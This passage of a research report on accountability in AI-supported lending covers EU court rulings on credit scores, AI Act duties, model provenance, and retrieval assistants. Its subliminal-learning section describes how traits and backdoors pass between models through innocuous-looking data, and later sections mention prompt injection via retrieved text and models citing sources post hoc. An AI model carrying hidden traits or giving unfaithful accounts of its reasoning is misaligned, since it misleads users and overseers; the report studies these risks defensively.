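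The origin of opacity matters most for remedy, because it determines who can do what. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm: recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it and prevention keeps it from happening. A lender can provide recourse by overriding a refusal and reparation by paying the applicant, whoever made the score, but only the vendor can repair the score. If the vendor has closed, the score can only be replaced. When nobody understands an encoder, even its maker can usually only retrain it and test whether the fault has gone.

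A lender deserves less blame for using an opaque component if it had no readable alternative, asked the vendor for reasons and tested what it could, and more if it preferred the opaque product because secrecy was convenient. Whether the lender inherited or created the opacity is at best a clue to these facts. A small lender in a market with one dominant credit agency may be nearly blameless for using that agency's secret formula, but a large bank that inherited the same formula is more to blame if it could have dictated terms and never tried.

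A blameless lender can therefore still owe an applicant a remedy. If the lender can't supply the explanation, someone else must, and European courts have had to decide who that is.

### SCHUFA and the missing explanation

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court records call OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but declined to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the decisions.

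The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Someone subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision. The administrative court in Wiesbaden recognized that SCHUFA would then owe no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it lacked the information.

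In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union closed the gap by treating the score itself as a decision. The court found that three conditions were met. First, the GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the word is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will pay. Second, nobody disputed that the scoring was automated profiling. Third, the score affected OQ significantly because, on the Wiesbaden court's findings, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was poor. Scoring therefore counts as an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

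The Court then gave its own reasons for refusing a narrower reading, which went beyond the missing explanation. If the score were only a "preparatory act", it said, companies could get around the rule on automated decisions. Scoring would escape the limits on when such decisions are allowed, the safeguards for the person concerned and the restrictions on sensitive data, even though the score largely settled the outcome. The Court also adopted the point about information and stated it more generally. Under the narrower reading, the applicant could not claim the explanation from the agency, and the lender "generally does not have it", even if its refusal also counted as an automated decision.

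The ruling thus puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information, if that company's output was decisive. It doesn't excuse the lender, since the Court left open whether the lender's own act might also be an automated decision. The ruling also means that such scoring is prohibited unless the person consented, a contract required it, or a law with suitable safeguards authorised it.

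The same score can be a decision or not, depending on what another company does with it. Readable scorecards make this hard to judge. If the FICO scorecard were in use in Europe, it isn't obvious who would win a dispute over whether ExternalRiskEstimate was a decision. A lender could argue that it was only one of 23 inputs, and an applicant could reply that it alone predicts default almost as well as the whole scorecard.

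### Trade secrets in Austria

The ruling left SCHUFA's other defence, trade secrecy, for a later case. In that case, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this explanation was not enough. The agency supplied nothing more, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcement said it was satisfied.

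CK went to court again, and the judge appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want a check because the information CK had already received, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, while the assessment that lost her the contract had apparently been unfavorable.

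In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of how the automated decision came about. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency really had made two assessments with different results, it would also have to explain the difference.

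The judgment addresses two reasons a scoring company might give for not opening its model: complexity and secrecy. Complexity does not relieve the company of its duty to explain, so a company that bases decisions on a model it can't explain seems to be taking a legal risk, not just inheriting a problem. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court ruled that Austrian law could not exclude access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

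Two limits remain. The right belongs to the applicant, so the phone company or bank that bought the score may understand it no better. And an explanation of the score may not explain the refusal. Suppose the agency says that paying off a debt would raise an applicant's score from 62 to 70. If the bank's cut-off, which only the bank knows, is 72, following this advice won't get the applicant a loan.

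### Germany since the ruling

The 2023 judgment left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which regulates the use of scores, could authorise SCHUFA's practice. The court had serious doubts, partly because the paragraph covers the use of a score and not its calculation. Bergmann (2026) writes in *SCHUFA-Score* that the judgment changed little in Germany at first because the Act contained an exception. German courts also required claimants to point to an actual decision. In July 2025, for example, the higher regional court in Munich held that an injunction was not justified where the claimant had not shown a decision that rested mainly on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

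In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on four claims against SCHUFA. The information SCHUFA had sent the claimants in 2023 included their scores, rating levels, estimated probabilities of payment, and the types of data used with the associated risk of default (Schebitz, 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*). The claimants wanted to know how the calculation worked. The higher regional court in Dresden had partly agreed with them, but the federal court set aside its judgments and sent the cases back because the Dresden court had not properly examined whether anyone had made a significant decision based on the scores.

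Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that SCHUFA owes this further explanation only if the score was decisive for something with serious consequences, such as a refused contract. Applicants have to prove that, but the court presumes that the score was the reason if SCHUFA sent it to a company and a refusal followed soon afterwards. Where applicants have a right to the explanation, the letters of 2023 were not sufficient. The court in Dresden still has to decide how much detail SCHUFA must give.

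Nicolas's headline calls this a win for the data collectors, while Bergmann's says it strengthens the right to information. Both have a point, since SCHUFA won the appeal but the presumption solves a practical problem that the European ruling had created. Without the presumption, an applicant would have had to prove how strongly a bank relied on a score, which only the bank knew.

Since March 2026, SCHUFA has used a scoring model with twelve published criteria in place of one from 2008, which is due to be phased out by the end of 2028. According to Bergmann, the new criteria include late payments, the age of the oldest bank contract and an existing property loan, which is worth up to 55 points. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the old score used about 100 criteria. The change suggests that the supplier could always have removed much of the opacity, though it doesn't explain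 past decisions made with the old score.

It may not explain all the new ones either. Hesse also reports that journalists at the broadcaster NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found further SCHUFA models alongside the readable one, including a separate mortgage score. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request, and that SCHUFA denies being less transparent than it claims. A mortgage applicant could therefore study the twelve criteria of a score that the bank didn't use, much as seems to have happened to CK in Vienna.

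### What the AI Act requires of suppliers

Data protection law gives rights to the applicant, while Article 25 of the EU's AI Act covers what the companies in a chain owe one another. It applies to high-risk systems, which include most AI used to assess individuals' creditworthiness. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops such a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

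Under Article 25(4), the provider and any third party that supplies a component, tool, service or process for the system must make a written agreement. This has to specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs in order to comply with the Act. A bank that builds its own high-risk lending model around a bought score could use this to demand documentation that the vendor would rather not give. (Bank supervisors have separate rules on vendor models.)

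Suppliers who make a component publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. So the maker of a small, specialised open encoder would not need an agreement with the bank, but the maker of a large general-purpose one could not rely on this exemption. Under the Act's recitals, suppliers need not compromise their trade secrets, so the vendor of a secret score could still dispute how much it must disclose.

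Under Article 25, a company also takes on the provider's duties for a system it did not make if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

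The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A postponement takes legal effect only through an amending regulation published in the EU's Official Journal, so companies can't rely on a political agreement alone.

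A written agreement can also transfer only what the supplier knows. Reed and colleagues make a similar point about the documentation the Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. A developer has to record the known risks of bias in its training data, but it doesn't have to predict how those risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London, and probably couldn't. For a secret credit score, the agreement could give the bank most of the information it lacks. If the component is an encoder that its own maker can't explain, the bank can obtain test results and a description of the training data, but not an explanation of the 212th number.

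## What records of origin can and cannot show about models and data

A supplier that can't explain its encoder can usually still say where the encoder came from. Provenance is the record of where a component or piece of data came from and what people did to it. It can support claims about who made the component, whether anyone has altered it since, and what went into it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a file from an unknown uploader may be unaltered, and a famous company may not know what was in its own training data.

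### Who made it

The usual evidence is documentation written by the maker. *A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models* (Barclay, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reviews several formats, some borrowed from other industries. Datasheets for datasets are modelled on the sheets that come with electronic parts. Model cards describe in a page or two what a model should and should not be used for and how well it works for different groups of people. FactSheets cover a whole AI service, which may combine many models.

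*Model Cards for Model Reporting* acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the person who writes it. Cards also go out of date. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version was running that day, with which prompts, and who approved it. A card written at release would not contain this information. The paper proposes an audit trail, a running log of technical changes and approvals in which later tampering can be detected.

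### Whether anyone has altered it

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. If anyone changes a single byte, the string changes too, so a user can detect the change by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the published one. An attacker who replaces the file might also replace the published hash, so the publisher signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

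The OpenSSF Model Signing specification covers signing all the files in a model's directory. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but checking the signatures at download is still a manual step, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). Many developers skip such checks. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes "provenance-blind integration", in which developers write correct code that loads a model without verifying its identity or integrity.

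A valid signature may also cover a different file from the one people use. Many people run a quantized copy of a model, in which someone has rounded the weights to a few bits each to save memory. That person is often a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the conversion as

$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M; E)$$

where *W* is the original weights, *θ* the rounding recipe, *C* the calibration data, *M* the other parts of the model file and *E* the software and hardware that did the work. The maker's signature on *W* does not cover *Q*. The third party can sign *Q*, but a dishonest one can sign a sabotaged copy just as validly. To link *Q* to *W*, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes.

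Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Of the 198 that contained a suitable file, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. All lacked a full description of *E*, for which the file format has no field. The problem is less serious than these results suggest. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, the researchers could not reproduce any of the main four-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, a more detailed rounding recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. Publishers could easily record both details.

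An exact match shows that the conversion was faithful, but it would also preserve any backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) in the original weights.

### What went into it

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, much as a manufacturer's bill of materials lists the parts of a product. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 13 other countries updated their common baseline for SBOMs. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) calls for the name, version, producer, licence and hash of every component, including components nested inside others at any depth. In the pipeline graph, the list should therefore include all of a system's ancestors, not only its parents.

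If a supplier's list is missing information, it should state whether the supplier doesn't know the information or is withholding it. A buyer can then tell whether negotiating with the supplier could get it.

CISA's document adds no fields specific to AI. For these it refers to the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, which outlined the idea in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements in seven groups, covering the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Several fields bear directly on the three claims:

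| Claim | Fields in the G7 list |
|---|---|
| Who made it | Producer of the system and of each model |
| Nobody has altered it | Hashes of models and datasets |
| What went into it | System components, the models from which each model was fine-tuned or distilled, the origin and processing of datasets, and how any synthetic data was made |

CISA's document specifies one producer per component, while the G7 list allows several for a model because one company may have pretrained it and another fine-tuned it.

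The G7 elements are voluntary and likely to change as AI develops, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. An SBOM's author can sign it, but the signature only shows that the SBOM has not changed since it was signed. CISA treats accuracy and completeness as matters that need other checks.

Most public models would have incomplete bills of materials. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. Every bill had all the required fields, but these are only the minimum needed to identify the model. Fields on limitations, safety risks and environmental impact were often weak or empty. The study measured whether a field had content, not whether the content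 was true.

Outsiders can fill some gaps from public sources. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to chart relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They warn that such documents omit private deals, so a lender's contract with a score vendor could easily be missing.

### Testing descent without records

If nobody recorded where a model came from, researchers can test whether it descends from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares two models' weights and measures how unlikely their similarity would be if the models had been trained independently.

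To find out, the researchers create many altered copies of a model's weights that would have been just as likely as the original if the two models were independent. One way to do this is to renumber the units inside the network, which rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes. If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, unit 5 in one still resembles unit 5 in the other, and renumbering destroys the match. With *N* copies, of which *k* are at least as similar to the second model as the original is, the p-value is

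$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+N}$$

If none of 99 copies is as similar, *p* is 0.01. The researchers used their method to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

The threshold sets the rate of false alarms. At 0.01, the test will wrongly flag about one in a hundred pairs of independent models as related, so checking a model against 1,000 unrelated ones should produce about ten false matches. The threshold does not limit how often the test misses models that are related. For example, an owner could hide a model's descent from a simple comparison of weights by renumbering its units before release.

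*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares outputs instead, so its method also works on models whose weights are secret. The test treats two models as related by descent if their outputs are more alike than expected. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms and a larger sample reduces misses, but neither helps if similarity is a poor indicator of descent. A heavily modified descendant may no longer resemble its parent, and two independent models may be alike, perhaps because their makers used much the same data. The real error rate can therefore be higher than the threshold implies.

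### A perfectly documented black box

Suppose a lender buys a neural network that scores credit risk, along with a complete record of its origin. The record includes the maker's name, every training file with its hash, the code, the settings and the random seed, and the lender has verified its signature. If an applicant scores 33 and asks why, the lender can tell from the record who built the network and from which files, but not why it produced that score.

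In principle, this record determines everything the network does, because someone with enough computing power could repeat the training and get the same weights. But they still couldn't explain the network. To learn how it treats young borrowers, they would have to test it on young borrowers, which they could have done without the record. By contrast, anyone can work out what a list of five rules will do, even if nobody knows where the list came from.

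The record can help with other questions. For example, if researchers later discredit a dataset, the lender can look up whether its network used it. Barclay and colleagues therefore describe transparency about origins as a complement to explanations of outputs.

### Subliminal learning

Sometimes the origin of data is a better warning than its content. In subliminal learning, a language model acquires a trait from another model's outputs even though they appear to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first showed this in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure:

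1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. The teacher responds to unrelated prompts, such as requests to continue a series of numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on these responses.
4. They ask the student questions related to the trait.

Before the third step, researchers filter out any visible reference to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained its students on 10,000 filtered samples, then asked each one 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "845, 778, 982" as an example of the numbers and "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of a student's answer. Students only sometimes inherit the trait, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

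Someone checking this data would see only numbers and probably approve it. A one-line note that the numbers came from a model told to love cats would be more informative. Researchers have also transferred backdoors this way, so the same risk applies to more serious traits.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Under certain conditions, training such a student on the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

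Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition on two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. They trained some students on numbers from a biased teacher and control students on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a biased teacher's student became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal, and how much the animal's probability typically rose in those cases.

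| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

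Transfer was much stronger within the same model, but it also occurred between different models. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 students beat every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 229. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared initial weights are necessary, because a student can trace a shift in the numbers back to the same bias only if its internal structures match the teacher's. The paper treats the teacher as essentially a random network, which would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect in earlier studies. Tang and colleagues got a different result. When they generated new sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number, the sequences kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. The earlier studies used models trained to follow instructions, which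 may explain part of the difference. Buyers of training data should therefore be most cautious about data from relatives of their own models, but they can't assume that data from an unrelated model is safe.

Inspection can be useful, since a statistician could find unusual number frequencies. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that recovered a teacher's trait from the training data, and its own method identifies traits from the change in the student's weights. But that method relies on measurements from the base model, and unusual frequencies are easiest to spot beside an unbiased model's numbers. In both cases, the inspector benefits from knowing which model to use for comparison.

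Other experiments by Tang and colleagues make an even stronger case for provenance. The student wrote its own training text, starting from ordinary documents, and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each next word. The student still acquired the teacher's preference. A record of where the text came from would have omitted the teacher unless it also covered the training process, as the G7 field for distillation does.

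Knowing which model the teacher was may not be enough to understand what it passed on either. When the researchers moved statements of the preference from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased as before but passed on much less of its bias. First-person statements gave the teacher a stronger preference than third-person ones, yet the student acquired less of it. Tang and colleagues conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data as well as its behaviour.

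### How record-keeping changes organisations

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Accountability Capture* that organisations rearrange their work to make it recordable, and that employees adjust to the records. They surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of information to meet performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

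Records can also give managers more power over staff. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". These are self-reports from an online panel, mostly from people with five years' experience or less, and cover all kinds of records. They show that such effects occur, but not how often provenance records cause them.

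A tamper-evident audit trail would expose employees who change data before an audit and restore it afterwards. But it would also record who gave each approval and when, giving managers more information for monitoring staff.

Power between companies also affects which records get made. Cen and colleagues point out that organisations gain power when others depend on them for scarce inputs. A large bank could probably make a small vendor document everything, but a dominant credit agency could refuse the same request from a small lender. Without a legal duty to provide records, the most detailed ones may therefore come from the companies with the least influence.

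More records don't always make a system easier to understand. Cobbe, Lee and Singh warn in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) that too much information can obscure what matters, and that incomplete records can suggest that a problem lies in the wrong place. If a lender logs every change to its own scorecard but has no records for a score it buys, an investigator looking for the cause of a wrong refusal will find many possible causes, all of them in the scorecard, even if the error came from the purchased score.

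## Retrieved documents and tool outputs that arrive while a system runs

A bill of materials can list a system's retriever and its document collection, but not the passages the retriever will later select. Suppose a bank gives its loan officers an assistant that answers questions from policy documents and the web. An officer asks whether rent from a lodger counts as income. The assistant retrieves five passages, all of which the officer can read, and answers "Yes, up to half of it", with a citation.

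Retrieved passages change with each question, so nobody can examine them all in advance. They are also ordinary text, and a language model may treat a sentence in a retrieved page as an instruction. Reading a passage also doesn't show whether its author is reliable or whether the passage affected the answer.

### From question to answer

The usual name for this design is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Most versions use a dense retriever, which compares embeddings, and work in five steps:

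1. The officer types a question. In many systems, a language model rewrites it before the search.
2. An encoder turns the query into an embedding. It has already done the same for every passage in the collection.
3. The retriever ranks the passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's.
4. It selects the top few, say five, and drops the rest.
5. A language model receives the question and the five passages and writes the answer.

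The officer could read the rewritten query in a log. The embeddings at the second step are opaque, and so is the ranking, because each similarity score is a sum of hundreds of products of the embeddings' numbers. The rule at the fourth step, "take the five highest scores", is as simple as any rule on a scorecard, but the officer never sees the sixth passage, which may have contained an exception for lodgers. The language model at the fifth step is also opaque.

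An embedding's length also limits which passages a search can return together. Suppose each embedding were a single number and a passage's score were its number times the query's. A positive query would rank the passages from the largest number to the smallest, and a negative one would reverse the order. Four passages make six possible pairs, but a search for the best two could return only the two largest or the two smallest. Real embeddings are much longer and allow far more combinations, but *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that a limit remains. Even leading models failed on the simple queries the paper uses to test it.

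### What retrievers favour

Researchers can test a retriever without understanding its embeddings by giving it pairs of documents that differ in one respect. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) found that retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, put the answer near the beginning, repeated the name in the question or spelled it the same way. In a test that combined several of these features, one document repeated the name but lacked the answer, while the other had the answer between two blocks of unrelated sentences. Eight retrievers gave the document with the answer a higher score in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases.

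That test was a deliberate worst case. Dragon RoBERTa, one of the eight, succeeded 0.8% of the time on it, but on ordinary questions its top ten results included 75% of the relevant passages from a collection of 2.7 million. So the retriever is useful on average, but the officer can't tell from a list of results whether this question is one of the bad cases.

Rewriting the question with a language model may reduce these biases, though it adds another opaque component. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested six retrievers for four of the biases and found a statistically significant bias in 21 of the 24 combinations. After a language model rewrote the questions, the number fell to 13. Their measure of bias, the t-statistic, fell by 54% on average. But a t-statistic divides the average preference by its standard error, so it also falls if the scores become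 more variable. Goyal and colleagues attribute the improvement from simple rewriting to this added variability. Rewriting also failed when several biases occurred together.

The position bias comes largely from training data. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models on questions whose answers were all at the beginning, all in the middle or all at the end of a document. Each model came to favour the position it was trained on. Training on an even mixture reduced sensitivity to position by 56–87%, without an obvious loss of quality. A bank that downloads a retriever therefore inherits a bias that the retriever's developer could mostly have removed. Training may also explain why many retrievers rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers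 to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces this preference to training on examples that people have labelled as relevant.

Most retrievers are built on language models that already contain many facts, so a retriever may also favour passages that give the answer its underlying model rates as more likely. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) measured how much more likely one answer was than another under each retriever's underlying model, then compared the retriever's scores for passages that were identical except for the answer. In eight retrievers, the correlation between the difference in likelihood and the difference in scores was 0.21 to 0.52, so likelihood accounted for about 4% to 27% of the variation. The correlation was weaker but still positive when the passage with the likelier answer was about a different relation. The test used short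 artificial sentences, but the bias could matter for facts that change. If the bank's old limit on lodgers' rent was widely published, the retriever might rank an old page above the new policy.

None of these scores measures whether a passage is true. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the document that retrievers favoured, the retrievers still ranked that document above the correct one every time. Language models did worse with the false document than with no document.

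### Correct citations and faithful ones

The assistant's citation seems to show the officer where the answer came from. A citation is correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage caused the model to make the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separates these two properties, though its formal definition of a faithful citation also requires it to be correct.

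Suppose the model learned in training that lenders usually count half of a lodger's rent. It answers with that figure, then cites a policy passage that happens to agree. The citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The officer gets the right answer this time, but if the bank lowers the share to a quarter next month and the passage changes, the model may still answer half.

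To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 2024 model designed to answer from documents. They copied a few words from an answer into another document and asked the question again. If the model then cited that document for the same statement, it was probably just matching words. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before.

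In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they pasted four words of the answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary instead.

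A control without the pasted words showed that one version of the test was misleading. In that version, the altered document was one that the model had already cited for another sentence. On one set of questions, the model cited it in 58 of 69 cases with the pasted words and in all 69 without them. The main version used relevant documents that the model had not cited for the claim. The model never cited these without the pasted words, so the words caused the change. The table shows how often the citation moved, for the original model and for three search agents that other teams had trained from it by rewarding correct answers.

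| Questions | Original model | Search agents |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8–14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 7.5–13.4% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.6–18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 3.6–5.9% |

Training for correct answers did not make the citations more faithful, presumably because the reward never depended on the citations. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement.

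The 57% and 14% figures aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different models and chose and counted cases differently. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may do better or worse. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test shows that citations can follow matching words, but someone would have to remove the passage to find out whether the original answer came from the model's memory.

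### Removing a passage to see what changes

Context attribution estimates how much each part of a prompt affects the answer. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one part and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes:

$$\text{effect}_i = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{all passages}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{all except } i)$$

If the answer about lodgers has a probability of 0.8 with all five passages and 0.2 without passage 2, the effect of passage 2 is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability stays at 0.8 without passage 4, the effect of passage 4 is zero. A variant in *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) removes one sentence at a time and compares the model's full probability distributions over possible next words with and without it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) suggests treating the sources with the highest scores as citations.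 These citations would be based on a measured effect instead of the model's own account.

A score of zero is harder to interpret. If two passages state the same rule, removing either one may not change the output, so both may score zero even though the output depends on having one of them. A passage may also score zero because the model already learned the rule in training.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied both problems. To test for duplicated information, they checked whether the highest-scoring passage was enough to answer a question and whether the model could answer without it. For Llama 3 8B, the top passage chosen by the TokenShapley method restored 46% of the accuracy that the full set of passages added, but removing it eliminated only 6%, probably because other passages contained the same information. For another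 method, TracLLM, the figures were 50% and 75%.

The researchers also compared the scores before and after training a model on some of the documents. With Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 for the four methods, where 1 means identical rankings. They could not adapt the methods to tell whether knowledge came from a passage or from training.

Trinh and colleagues consider the low scores for familiar facts unfaithful, but whether the scores are wrong depends on what an officer wants to know. If removing a passage doesn't change the answer, the answer did not depend on that passage alone, so an officer who wants to know what caused the answer should see a low score. The same score could mislead an officer who needs evidence for the file, because it would make a passage that states the rule exactly look irrelevant.

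Cost is another problem. Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for each part it removes, so scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) in a 10,000-token prompt takes 10,000 runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, found a method that needs on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

runs to estimate all the values with an error proportional to *ε*. For *ε* = 0.01 this is about 215, multiplied by some constant, whether the prompt has 10,000 tokens or a million. Each run costs more than an ordinary one. The guarantee holds if the model is "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions between tokens contribute little. Liaw and colleagues found signs of this in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model.

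Their method also requires access to the model's internal calculations. ContextCite, an older method that estimates effects by repeatedly removing parts of the context, needs the model's full output probabilities, according to *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025). A bank that uses a model through another company's web service may have access to neither. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is not a reliable substitute, because it is becoming a less complete record of how they reach answers, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

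### Tool outputs that someone can recompute

Some tool outputs are much easier to check than a model's answer. Suppose the bank's assistant uses a calculator to find the monthly payment on a €10,000 loan over five years at 0.5% a month, and the calculator returns €193.33. Anyone can confirm this with a different calculator, even if the first one's code is secret, because the question has one right answer and several independent ways to reach it. Recomputing the payment checks only the arithmetic, so it won't reveal a mistake if the assistant should have sent a rate of 0.6%. A balance or an exchange rate is also checkable if someone keeps a dated copy of the data.

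Search results have no single correct order, and a second search engine would probably rank them differently. Repeating the search on a saved copy of the collection shows at most that the log is accurate.

The same question can produce different results when it is worded differently. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) rewrote 4,999 health questions with features of African American Language, without changing their content. All six retrievers they tested then ranked the doctor's original answer lower on average. They also wrote pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning questions about the same news story, and the results leaned towards the asker's side. The political effect was small, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning article in the top ten with a right-leaning one for every four to nine pairs of questions. One of the six retrievers,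 BM25, showed both effects even though it scores passages by the words they share with the query, so a person could recompute its scores by hand.

A verdict from another model is no easier to check. If the assistant asks a second model whether an applicant's letter is genuine, the bank can rerun that model to see whether its answers are consistent. But as with ExternalRiskEstimate, the bank has no independent way to check whether a single verdict is right.

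### Labels that travel with the data

Tool outputs and retrieved pages can also contain text that a model mistakes for an instruction. Some designs limit the damage without relying on the model to recognise such text. They use information-flow control, an older computer security technique that labels each piece of data and uses the label to restrict what the data may influence.

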